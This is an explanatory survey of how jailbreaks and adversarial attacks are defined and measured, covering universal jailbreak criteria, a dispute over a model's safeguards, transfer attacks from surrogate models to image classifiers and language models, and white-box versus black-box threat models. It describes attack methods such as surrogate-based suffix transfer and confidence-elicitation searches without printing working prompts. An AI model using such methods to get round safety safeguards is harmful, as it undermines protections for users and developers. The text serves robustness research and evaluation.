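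Under this rule, a jailbreak that succeeds on 80% of biological requests and no others is universal, even though its average across the five areas is 16%, whereas one that succeeds on 70% of requests in every area is not universal. The rule is suitable when the attacker has a single aim, but reports of the result have to state the number of areas.

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations on each model. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate set of 500 combinations guided by experts, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 231 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none were for the other two models.

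Universal jailbreaks could exist even though the count was zero. If the 1,000 combinations were a simple random sample, the result would still be compatible with about 0.3% of all combinations being universal. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that could be 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

### OpenAI's prize and Davies's recipe

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. A single prompt, entered in a new chat, had to get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions without triggering moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, added GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000.

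An earlier version, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), offered $25,000 for one prompt that cleared all ten questions, but only $10,000 for clearing them with several prompts.

The rule is strict because a prompt must get all five answers, but five questions are too few to show how widely it works. A prompt that works on 80% of similar questions has a 33% chance of succeeding on five chosen at random. One that works on half has a 3% chance, but someone who tries 20 such prompts has a 47% chance that at least one succeeds on all five, if their results are independent. If entrants can also adjust their prompts to the five questions that decide the prize, only new questions can show whether the winning prompt works more widely.

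In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing models for the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies defines a universal jailbreak as a "recipe" that lets a user carry out a harmful process requiring many interactions with the model. The recipe must consistently produce accurate harmful information, so one toxic reply is not enough.

| Attack | OpenAI's 2026 rule | Davies's definition |
|---|---|---|
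| One prompt that answers all five questions but fails on follow-ups | Universal | Probably not |
| A reusable recipe that needs different wording for each question | Not universal | Universal, if it works consistently |
| One prompt that reliably supports a long harmful project but sets off moderation | Not universal | Depends on whether moderation stops the project |

OpenAI's rule is easier to apply because the prompt and the questions are fixed. Davies's is closer to the danger that developers want to prevent, but a tester has to decide how much adaptation a recipe allows and which interactions the process needs. A jailbreak can also be universal in his sense within only one subject. For one model, his team took about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes to find one for other harmful requests.

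### The dispute over Fable 5

The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks became part of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards for general use, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department required a licence before foreign nationals could use either. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog and the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office confirm the order. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

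Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as a method that "can very broadly bypass the model's safeguards" and unblock a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anthropic said testers had not found a universal jailbreak. It attributed the directive to a jailbreak and said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users.

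In its letter, the government gave a different reason. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited possible use of the models by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The two explanations are compatible, because a foreign agency could use a jailbreak to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Ghaffary and Eastland's Bloomberg article *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that reversing the order depended on easing White House concerns about people getting around the guardrails.

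In a letter of 26 June, the government first let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* confirms.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, reports that researchers at Amazon used the jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

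These tests are better evidence about severity than about breadth. If a jailbreak unlocked fifty kinds of task that weaker models would do anyway, it would be broad but give an attacker little. The report contained only a few related results, and testers had found nothing broader in thousands of hours, which suggests that the Fable 5 jailbreak was narrow. Timm and colleagues' later result also suggests this, but they tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

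Anthropic's description also changed slightly. On 30 June, it distinguished three kinds of jailbreak. Minor jailbreaks unblock requests that the safeguards stop only as a precaution, narrow harmful jailbreaks unblock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks unblock an entire class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far as minor. The exploit code makes that debatable, because a list Anthropic published in July includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. Even if the jailbreak was harmful, one exploit would not make it universal.

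### Breadth, reliability and severity

A success rate of 80% can describe two very different universal jailbreaks. One might always work on 80% of requests and never on the rest, while another works 80% of the time on every request. A definition for models that sample their output therefore needs two thresholds. If v(x) is the request x after the fixed change, one way to write it is

Pr(P(harmful | v(x)) ≥ ρ) ≥ 1 − δ.

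The inner probability is the chance that a single answer is harmful, and ρ sets how high that chance must be. The outer probability is over requests of a stated kind, and 1 − δ sets the share of those requests on which the jailbreak must be that reliable. With ρ = 0.9 and 1 − δ = 0.75, the first jailbreak qualifies because it works every time on 80% of requests, but the second fails because its success rate is below 90% on every request.

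How reliable an attack must be depends on the task. If a project needs 20 answers and each attempt has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all 20 succeed the first time is 12%. With up to three attempts at each answer, it rises to 98%, if the attacker can recognise a bad answer. Davies's definition should therefore state how many retries the recipe allows.

Severity is better measured separately from universality. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published in July 2026, scores a cyber jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many distinct tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. Only the second is universality. Unreliable output lowers the first score if the attacker needs expert knowledge to pick out the answers that work.

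On this scale, a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, however broad it is. A narrow or unreliable one can still get a high rating if it reveals, for example, a new critical flaw in widely used software. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been severe, but the same output today would get the lowest rating because ordinary scanners already detect the flaw.

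## Transferable attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial input using one model, called the surrogate, and submits it to another model. For example, someone who wants to fool a bank's private fraud detector could train a similar detector on public data, find an input that fools it, and hope the bank's detector makes the same mistake. An attack can transfer without being universal, because a change that works on only one input may still fool several models.

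Researchers use the word "transfer" for three things:

- A property of one input. An altered input x′ transfers from f to g if it fools both.
- An average for an attack method. The method's transfer rate is the share of its altered inputs that carry over from f to g.
- A route of attack. Someone without access to g can build the input on f instead.

A method that transfers 5% of the time is useful to a spammer who can send thousands of messages, but not to someone with one chance to walk past an airport camera. A researcher with access to both models can find an input that fools both by testing many inputs on g, but that doesn't show an outsider could have found it.

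For a single input, Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, use these two tests:

untargeted transfer: f(x′) ≠ f(x) and g(x′) ≠ g(x)

targeted transfer: g(x′) ≠ g(x) and g(x′) = f(x′).

Both test whether the prediction changes. "Targeted" here means g gives the same new label as f, even if the attacker didn't choose that label in advance.

### Joint and conditional rates

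Suppose an attacker alters 100 inputs. Fifty of them fool f, and 40 of those 50 also fool g. The joint rate, the share of all inputs that fool both models, is 40%. The conditional rate, the share of inputs fooling f that also fool g, is 80%.

The joint rate depends on how well the attack works on f. If a better search fooled f on all 100 inputs and 80% of them still fooled g, the joint rate would double to 80%, even though the models would be no more alike. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, prefers the conditional rate for this reason.

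Both rates can include mistakes that the attack did not cause. Suppose g had already misclassified 10 of the 40 originals, and that both models classified every other original correctly. Excluding those 10 leaves 40 inputs that fool f, of which 30 also fool g. The conditional rate falls to 75%, and the joint rate to 33% (30 of the remaining 90). If g had misclassified all 40 originals, there would be no evidence of transfer, but the uncorrected conditional rate would still be 80%.

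Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's definition therefore requires both models to be right about the original. If y is the correct label, the rate is

Pr(g(x′) ≠ y | f(x) = g(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y).

For a targeted attack with the chosen label t, both models must answer t on the altered input.

An attacker may care instead about the total number of altered inputs that fool g, since some do so without fooling f. If five of the other 50 inputs in the original example fooled g, submitting all 100 would produce 45 successes. An attacker who first tested the inputs on f and submitted only those that fooled it would get 40 successes from 50 attempts, which is better if the attacker needs to avoid failed attempts.

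### Transferring a chosen label

A chosen wrong label is harder to transfer than an error of any kind, because g has to make the same mistake as f.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured the difference in a benchmark of more than 100 attack methods. They built the altered images on ResNet-50, a standard image network, changing each pixel by at most 16/255, and tested them on 12 other systems, five of which had defences. The table covers five methods they tested with both goals. All five transform the image or the surrogate while computing gradients, so that the perturbation depends less on the details of one network.

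| Method | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling and rotating blocks of the image (BSR) | 72% | 17% |
| Warping the image (DeCoWA) | 73% | 17% |
| Changing the image's style (STM) | 71% | 11% |
| Learning which transformations to combine (L2T) | 75% | 53% |
| Applying random operators and perturbations (OPS) | 90% | 34% |

These averages leave out ResNet-50. The published averages include it, which raises BSR's figures to 74.0% and 23.6%. The targeted form of BSR succeeded on every image on ResNet-50, so its failures on the other networks are failures to transfer. The comparison between targeted and untargeted attacks isn't perfectly controlled, because the targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and the untargeted ones for 10.

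The untargeted column probably also includes ordinary errors, because Wang, Ge and colleagues count every wrong label on an altered image without subtracting the mistakes a model makes on unaltered ones. One defended network failed about 40% of the time under even the weakest attacks built on ResNet-50, but it gave the attacker's chosen label at most 0.2% of the time under four of the five methods in the table. It may have been wrong about many of the original images.

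### Conditions for a transfer-only test

In a test of transfer, the attack must receive no information about g. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker full access to one surrogate but no access to g's weights, gradients or outputs on trial inputs. The attacker submits the finished input without adapting it to g. An attack that starts on a surrogate and then adjusts the input using g's outputs is a query-based attack.

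They also argue that the usual limit of 16/255 is too large for untargeted attacks, because changes of that size may damage an image enough to cause errors in many models, even if the models share no particular weakness. Their main test therefore limits the change to 4/255. They also test targeted attacks at 16/255, since general damage is unlikely to produce one chosen label. They don't recommend targeted attacks at 4/255 as a main test, because most attacks almost never transferred a chosen label at that limit.

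The test has two other controls. It uses only inputs that every system in the comparison gets right before the attack, so that ordinary errors are not counted as transfer. It also includes pairs of networks with the same design, one trained to resist attacks and the other not, to check whether the design alone explains the transfer.

Some models are hard to fool even with full access. To allow for this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues also report a normalised rate:

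success of the transferred attack on g / success of a direct attack on g.

Suppose a transferred attack fools a well-defended model on 10% of inputs and a direct attack fools it on 20%. The normalised rate is 50%. If the transferred attack fools an undefended model on 40% of inputs and the direct attack fools it on 100%, the normalised rate is 40%. Both attacks fool the undefended model more often, but hiding the weights reduces the attacker's success rate by 60% for that model and by only 50% for the defended one.

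Limiting attacks to one surrogate makes methods easier to compare, but real attackers can use several. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, a standard untargeted attack built on ResNet-50 fooled Swin, a network with a very different design, on 28% of images. The same attack fooled Swin on 65% of images when it was built on four networks at once.

### Matching the surrogate to the defence

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine untargeted attacks on 181 models and found that the best surrogate depends on whether g has a defence. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on undefended surrogates raised the error rate of undefended models by 71 percentage points on average, while those built on the best-defended surrogate raised it by 22. Against defended models, undefended surrogates did worse, adding only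 2.5 points, compared with 9.0 for a surrogate with a medium-strength defence.

Earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates, so they understated the threat to defended models. On CIFAR-10, the most effective attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.61 points of error to defended models, while the most effective attack from a defended surrogate added 17.19, or 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the added error rose from about 3.7 to 7.9 points, a factor of 2.15. The ImageNet figure is an expected value from a game in which the attacker and defender each choose whether to use a defended model.

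These factors count only the errors that the attack added. Defended CIFAR-10 models already misclassified 12.3% of unaltered images. The better surrogate raised their total error rate under attack from 16.9% to 29.5%, a factor of 1.7. On ImageNet, the total rose from 32.0% to 36.2%. The earlier tests missed most of the attack's effect, but the defended models still classified most images correctly.

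Whether the surrogate had a defence at all mattered, but a more robust surrogate wasn't consistently better than a less robust one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues similarly found that transfer could be weak between two networks of the same design if only one was robust, and stronger between robust networks of different designs. This may be because defences make models more alike. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that training networks to respond less sharply to changes in the input made each one harder to fool, but also made adversarial inputs more likely to transfer between them.

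### Predicting whether one input will transfer

Most early studies measured average transfer rates, often between 30% and 70%. Katzir and Elovici asked in 2021 whether an attacker could know in advance if a particular input would work. They give the example of someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success would be too low.

Their first experiment gave the attacker almost everything except g's weights. They trained one network on MNIST as the surrogate and 100 more with the same design, training data and method but different random starting weights. They then altered 1,000 digits in 100 different ways each. On average, an altered digit fooled 8% of the other networks, and 2% gave it the same wrong label as the surrogate. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the averages were 36% and 23%.

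They next trained two CIFAR-10 surrogates that differed only in their starting weights, and ran the same attack on each. The untargeted results matched 80% of the time, mainly because so many attacks failed from both surrogates. Agreement fell to 27% for untargeted transfer and 14% for targeted transfer among cases where an altered image from at least one surrogate fooled at least one of the 100 networks. Katzir and Elovici concluded that predicting transfer for a given input is "practically impossible" without g's internal parameters.

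That conclusion is too strong for what they measured. On MNIST, different alterations of the same digit had very similar average transfer rates, while the rates for different digits varied widely. An attacker could therefore make transfer more likely by choosing a digit with a high rate. The attack also produced images very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where a small difference between networks can change the classification. Images pushed further past the boundary might have transferred more reliably.

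An estimate of how well an input transfers, made with one kind of model, may still be useless for another kind. When Katzir and Elovici tested the altered digits on random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees, the average transfer rate was 74%, compared with 8% for the neural networks. The correlation between an input's rates on the two kinds of model was only 0.24. Their results support a warning to attackers who must not fail, but not their broader claim that transfer is "not much of a threat to real-world systems", because an attacker who can try many inputs needs only a good average transfer rate.

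### Early claims about language models

When g is a language model, its ordinary errors are the harmful requests it answers without any attack. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines transfer as occurring when a prompt built for one model causes harmful behaviour in another, judged by a criterion fixed in advance. Its example is a jailbreak built for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that also works on OPT-125m, a tiny model never trained to refuse. OPT-125m might also have answered the request without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak's success alone is weak evidence of transfer.

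Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that GCG suffixes built on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots. Many people took this to mean that such suffixes would work on almost any model. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) also noted that triggers transfer, and called the reasons an open problem.

Meade and colleagues tested that belief in 2024. They built three new triggers on each of three groups of open models that Zou and colleagues had used as surrogates. On average, the triggers did not raise the success rate on Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, but they had some effect on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B.

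The three resistant models, unlike MPT and Guanaco, had been through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. But OpenChat-3.5 resisted some of the triggers without this training, so the training method doesn't explain every result.

Building the triggers on resistant models didn't solve the problem. Triggers built for Llama 2-13B raised success on that model by only four points on average, so there was little to transfer. A low success rate on the target model g can therefore mean either that the search failed on the source model f or that the triggers that worked on f didn't transfer.

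Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5-Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4. OpenAI may have blocked such triggers between the two studies. Meade and colleagues also used a safety classifier to judge responses, whereas Zou and colleagues had looked for refusal phrases. The two sets of results are compatible, because some GCG suffixes transfer but the method doesn't reliably produce them. Meade and colleagues say they don't rule out transferable triggers for the resistant models.

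### Later results on language models

Prompts in ordinary language seem to transfer better than strings of odd tokens. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares GCG's suffixes with PAIR's rewritten requests. PAIR's jailbreaks built on Vicuna transferred better than GCG's to every model tested except GPT-3.5. The suggested reason is that prompts with a clear meaning exploit weaknesses that models share because they learned from similar data.

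*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examines why GCG suffixes fail to transfer by measuring how much each part of a prompt affects a model's interpretation of the user's intent. The suffix's share of the influence fell from 63% on the surrogate to 35% on the other model, so the harmful words had more influence there. Even the best methods are unreliable. In Xu and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the highest average transfer success rate was about 43%, for an attack that exploits a model's tendency to continue from an opening word such as "sure".

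Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak's strength and the similarity between two models help predict whether the jailbreak will transfer from one to the other. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt ten times. They measured a jailbreak's strength on the source model f by the average score of its ten answers, and its success on the target model g by the highest score.

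To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal numbers that each model computed for every prompt. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest numbers in each model. The similarity of the two models is

pairs of neighbours found in both models / pairs found in at least one.

A jailbreak's strength on model f better predicted its success on model g when the two models were more similar. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity therefore seems sufficient but not necessary for transfer.

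Angell and colleagues then made surrogates more similar to their target models. They trained each surrogate only on its target's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Prompts that were strong on the trained surrogate, and new suffixes built on it, then worked better on the target.

This may explain the early success on GPT-3.5-Turbo, since Vicuna, one of the surrogates, was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. Meade and colleagues' failures fit less well, because their triggers didn't transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, even though the two models come from the same family. But GCG found few strong triggers for those models, and Angell and colleagues' result concerns jailbreaks that are strong on the surrogate. They also warn that lenient judges can greatly overstate transfer.

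Attackers also need transfer less than they used to. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* argued in 2025 that transfer was a major risk because nobody had a way to build universal jailbreaks for large frontier models without access to their internals. By July 2026, Timm and colleagues had found such jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by trying combinations of techniques on the models themselves.

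### Models that share parts or training data

If f and g are the same model, an attack built on f is a direct attack on g. Fenaux and colleagues exclude such cases from their results. Cases in between are harder to classify. For example, a company might slightly retrain a public model and keep the new weights secret. An attacker can still download the original and build the attack on that. This is transfer because the company's model is different, but the attacker already knows most of it.

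Wang, Zheng and colleagues studied systems in which a purifier tries to remove perturbations from an image and a classifier then labels the cleaned image. They gave f and g different purifiers but the same classifier. At the 4/255 limit, attacks built on one purifier fooled systems with other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average.

They argue that the shared classifier doesn't explain this. Attacks built on weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones, although the classifier was the same. In a separate test on systems that answer questions about images, attacks built on an ordinary image-reading component transferred poorly to robust ones, although the rest of the system was the same. A shared part therefore isn't enough for strong transfer, but these results don't show how much transfer would remain if the classifiers differed too.

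They also claim that sharing the classifier doesn't relax their transfer-only conditions. This is hard to accept for the whole system, because an attacker with full access to f knows the exact weights of half of g. The 80.4% rate is good evidence about transfer between purifiers, but someone attacking a company with its own private classifier should expect a different rate.

Shared training data is a less direct source of knowledge about the target model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* counts attacks between models as transfer whether the models were trained on the same data or on different parts of it. Katzir and Elovici's MNIST networks were trained on identical data but shared few adversarial inputs. Still, shared data can help an attacker choose a surrogate, and a report that doesn't mention it may make the attack look more widely applicable than it is.

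Attacks built with Angell and colleagues' trained surrogates are a borderline case. The surrogates were trained on g's replies, so the attacker needed access to g beforehand, but none of those replies came from trying out an attack. Such an attack counts as transfer-only if the rule forbids only testing attacks on g, but not if it forbids any contact with g.

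## White-box, black-box and how to state a threat model

Two attackers can have the same model, images and pixel limit and still get very different success rates, because one can read the model's weights and the other can only send images and see labels. Researchers usually describe this difference with three terms. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define them by how much the attacker knows about the machine-learning system:

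- A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, the model's architecture (the layout of its layers) and its hyperparameters (settings that the developer chose, such as the length of training).
- A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to send inputs and receive predictions.
- A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights, or the weights without the training data.

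### What the three terms leave open

The terms overlap even within the NIST document. Its general definition of a white-box attacker includes knowledge of the training data, but its passage on white-box evasion mentions only the architecture and the weights. Someone who has downloaded a model but never seen its training data is therefore gray-box under the general definition and white-box under the evasion passage. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found the same confusion in security papers, where one team used "gray-box" for an attacker that another team called "white-box".

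"Black-box" leaves more questions open:

- Does the attacker see probabilities or only answers? Vassilev and colleagues count both cases as black-box. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, call an attacker who sees probabilities gray-box.
- How many queries may the attacker send? The definition sets no limit.
- Does the attacker know about the defence? Vassilev and colleagues include such knowledge in the white-box case, but they don't say how to classify someone who knows the defence and not the weights.
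- May the attacker use a surrogate? Apruzzese and colleagues quote one paper whose black-box attacker has no data for building a surrogate and another whose black-box attacker already has trained ones. Wang, Ge and colleagues treat transfer as a kind of black-box attack, while Fenaux and colleagues put it in a category of its own.
- Can the attacker set the temperature, write the system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message) or fine-tune the model, which means training it further? These are things an attacker can do, so a scale of knowledge doesn't cover them.

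As a result, the same term covers a visitor who shows their face to an office camera once and sees whether the door opens, and a customer who sends 100,000 images to a cloud service and gets back a probability for every label.

Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that most papers use "box" to mean the model, while a real attacker faces a whole system, in which other software prepares the input and acts on the output. They describe an attack on the step that shrinks an image before classification. The attack makes the shrunken image show something different from the original. The classifier labels the shrunken image correctly, but that label is wrong for the original, so the system fails even though the model made no error. An attacker who knows every weight in the model but nothing about the shrinking step has only partial knowledge of that system. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping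 the colour terms and stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component.

### Knowledge and capability

Knowing a model's weights is different from being able to change them. Vassilev and colleagues therefore list an attacker's capabilities separately from its knowledge. Someone attacking a classifier may control its training data, the model itself, its inputs or its source code, or may only be able to send queries. The table gives an example of each combination of knowing and changing the weights.

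| | Can't change the weights | Can change the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the weights | A company runs a public model on its own servers, and the attacker has downloaded the same model | The attacker runs a private copy of a public model |
| Doesn't know the weights | The attacker uses a chatbot through its website | The attacker pays a company to fine-tune its secret model on examples the attacker supplies |

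The fine-tuning customer has only black-box knowledge of the model, but may be able to train it to stop refusing. A plain request could then be enough, without an adversarial input. The person who downloaded the public model is close to a white-box attacker, but still has to find an input that works on the company's unchanged copy.

System prompts raise the same issue. A developer who builds an application on a language model can write the system prompt, while a user of the finished application usually can't even read it. If the prompt leaks, the user can read it but still can't change it.

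"Access" is similarly ambiguous because it can mean reading or changing. Apruzzese and colleagues found a paper that described its attacker as having both "no access to the target model" and "API access to the target model" in the same sentence. An API is an interface through which other software sends requests to a model. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend stating which type of access the attacker has to every component.

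### What the attacker needs to observe

Researchers also sort black-box attacks by the feedback they need from the attacked model.

A score-based attack needs numbers, such as the probability of each label. With these the attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing the weights. If J is the loss for the correct label, the gradient's entry for pixel i is approximately

(J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x)) / h,

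where h is a small number and x + h·eᵢ is the image with only pixel i brightened by h. One estimate for an MNIST digit takes 785 queries, one for the original and one for each of its 784 pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the same method would take 150,529 queries for a single step.

Attackers therefore use more efficient methods, such as random search, which changes many pixels at random and keeps the changes that help. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, reports that random search works best when the largest change to any pixel is limited. Some untargeted attacks often succeed in fewer than 100 queries.

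A decision-based attack needs only the final label. Small changes to the original image usually leave the label the same, so the attacker learns little from them. Many of these attacks therefore start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. If the label changes only once along the straight line between the two images, a binary search with ten queries locates the change to within a thousandth of the line's length. The attacker then searches along the boundary between the labels for a point closer to the original.

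A transfer attack needs no feedback from the attacked model, because the attacker builds the input on a surrogate model. Hiding the probabilities stops score-based attacks but not decision-based ones. Limiting queries hinders both but does not stop a transfer attack. Suya and colleagues use "hybrid" for attacks that combine a surrogate with queries, for example by using the surrogate to find a good starting point.

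Many commercial services fall between the first two cases because they return probabilities for only the most likely labels. Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for that situation and built another. They gave each attack 100,000 queries and the probability of the top label. The new attack did much better than the old one, but an attack that used only labels beat the new one in most of the comparison.

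An attacker who receives probabilities can always ignore them, so the best attack with probabilities can't be worse than the best attack without them. The result therefore shows that researchers had neglected this kind of access, not that the probabilities are useless. A low success rate for one score-based attack is weak evidence that a service can safely reveal probabilities.

Suya and colleagues also found papers that compared a new attack with older ones that had less information. In one case, they gave the older attack the surrogate models that the threat model allowed, and the paper's claim to have beaten it no longer held.

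### A model that states its own confidence

Formento and colleagues tested a case that is hard to classify, in which the attacker gets a score by asking a language model how confident it is. This works around the fact that many commercial models return only text, without probabilities.

They used two small open models, from the Llama 3 and Mistral families, to classify texts such as film reviews. They first prompted the model for several guesses at the label, 20 for most tasks, and then used a second prompt to get its confidence in each guess, on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". A program converted these words into points from 1 to 5, added up the points for each label and divided each sum by the total.

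Suppose a model makes 15 guesses of "positive" with high confidence (4 points each) and 5 of "negative" with low confidence (2 points each). If we ignore the small constants that the method adds, the estimate for "positive" is 60/70, or 86%. The attacker then replaces a word with a synonym. The model now makes 12 guesses of "positive" and 8 of "negative", all with medium confidence (3 points each), and the estimate falls to 36/60, or 60%. The label is "positive" both times, so an attacker who saw only labels would not know that the synonym helped. An attacker with the estimate can see that it did, and keeps it.

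The program repeated this for up to five words in each text. Formento and colleagues report that it succeeded more often than the leading label-only method, with fewer queries and less change to the meaning.

The attack is black-box under NIST's definition, since the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals. The model returns only text, as in a decision-based attack, but the search uses the stated confidence as a score, as in a score-based attack. This works if the stated confidence generally falls as the text gets closer to being misclassified, even if it doesn't equal the hidden probability. A threat model for a language model therefore needs to state what the attacker may ask as well as what the system returns. For example, a customer who posts a review on a shop's website couldn't use this method, because they control the review but not the instructions to the model.

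The two-prompt procedure also affects how queries are counted and what success means. Each check takes two calls to the model, so the report should state whether "one query" means one call or two. The label under attack is the one with the highest estimate across all the guesses, so a success means that this combined label changed. A single plain question about the same text might still get the right answer.

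### The case for white-box testing

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guide to testing defences, recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a code should stay secure even if the enemy knows the method, as long as the key is secret.

According to the guide, a defence may also keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by sending queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed list of numbers added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows what the output should be can subtract that from the actual output to recover the list.

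One argument for white-box testing is that it also covers weaker attackers, since someone who knows the weights can do everything an outsider can, and more. If no white-box attacker can succeed, no black-box attacker can either, but the reverse doesn't hold. White-box searches also find rare failures that random tests miss. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

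However, this reasoning applies to the best possible white-box attacker, and researchers can only run particular attacks. Suppose a defence rounds a classifier's scores to whole numbers. Tiny changes to the image then almost never change the scores, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method leaves the image unchanged. The white-box attack fails, although a decision-based or transfer attack may still work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls this gradient masking and advises checking for it with attacks that don't use gradients. If they do better than the gradient attacks, the white-box test was probably faulty.

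The attack also has to be adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker has to adapt again.

The same paper recommends counting an image as vulnerable if any of the attacks works on it. Union coverage similarly counts a request if any version of a jailbreak succeeds on it.

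There is good evidence that adaptive testing matters. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), researchers studied the papers and source code of 13 published defences, hypothesised why each might fail, and built attacks tailored to each one. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these attacks got around all 13 defences. The researchers who built the attacks add that some of the underlying techniques may still have merit, but that showing this takes a strong adaptive test.

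Secrecy can still help a defender. Fenaux and colleagues' transfer attacks worked better when the surrogate and the target either both had a defence or both lacked one, so even knowing whether a model has a defence can help an attacker. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, which is that a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. A company can test its model as if the attacker knew everything and still keep the details private.

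### Whether real attackers have such access

Apruzzese and colleagues object that real attackers seldom know as much as white-box tests assume, and have easier methods available. They searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also ran the phishing study that Vassilev and colleagues cite. The most common tricks in the 100 suspicious pages were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20).

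However, the phishing study looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain, so its sample would have missed any attack that made the detector confident that a page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell for certain how an attacker made a page. They wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their 2023 slides in answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

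Their description of Facebook's spam defences is more persuasive about queries. A post has to get past four layers, which look in turn for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and forbidden content. The first layer blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks need. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. A decision-based attack on the content classifier would therefore get very unreliable feedback.

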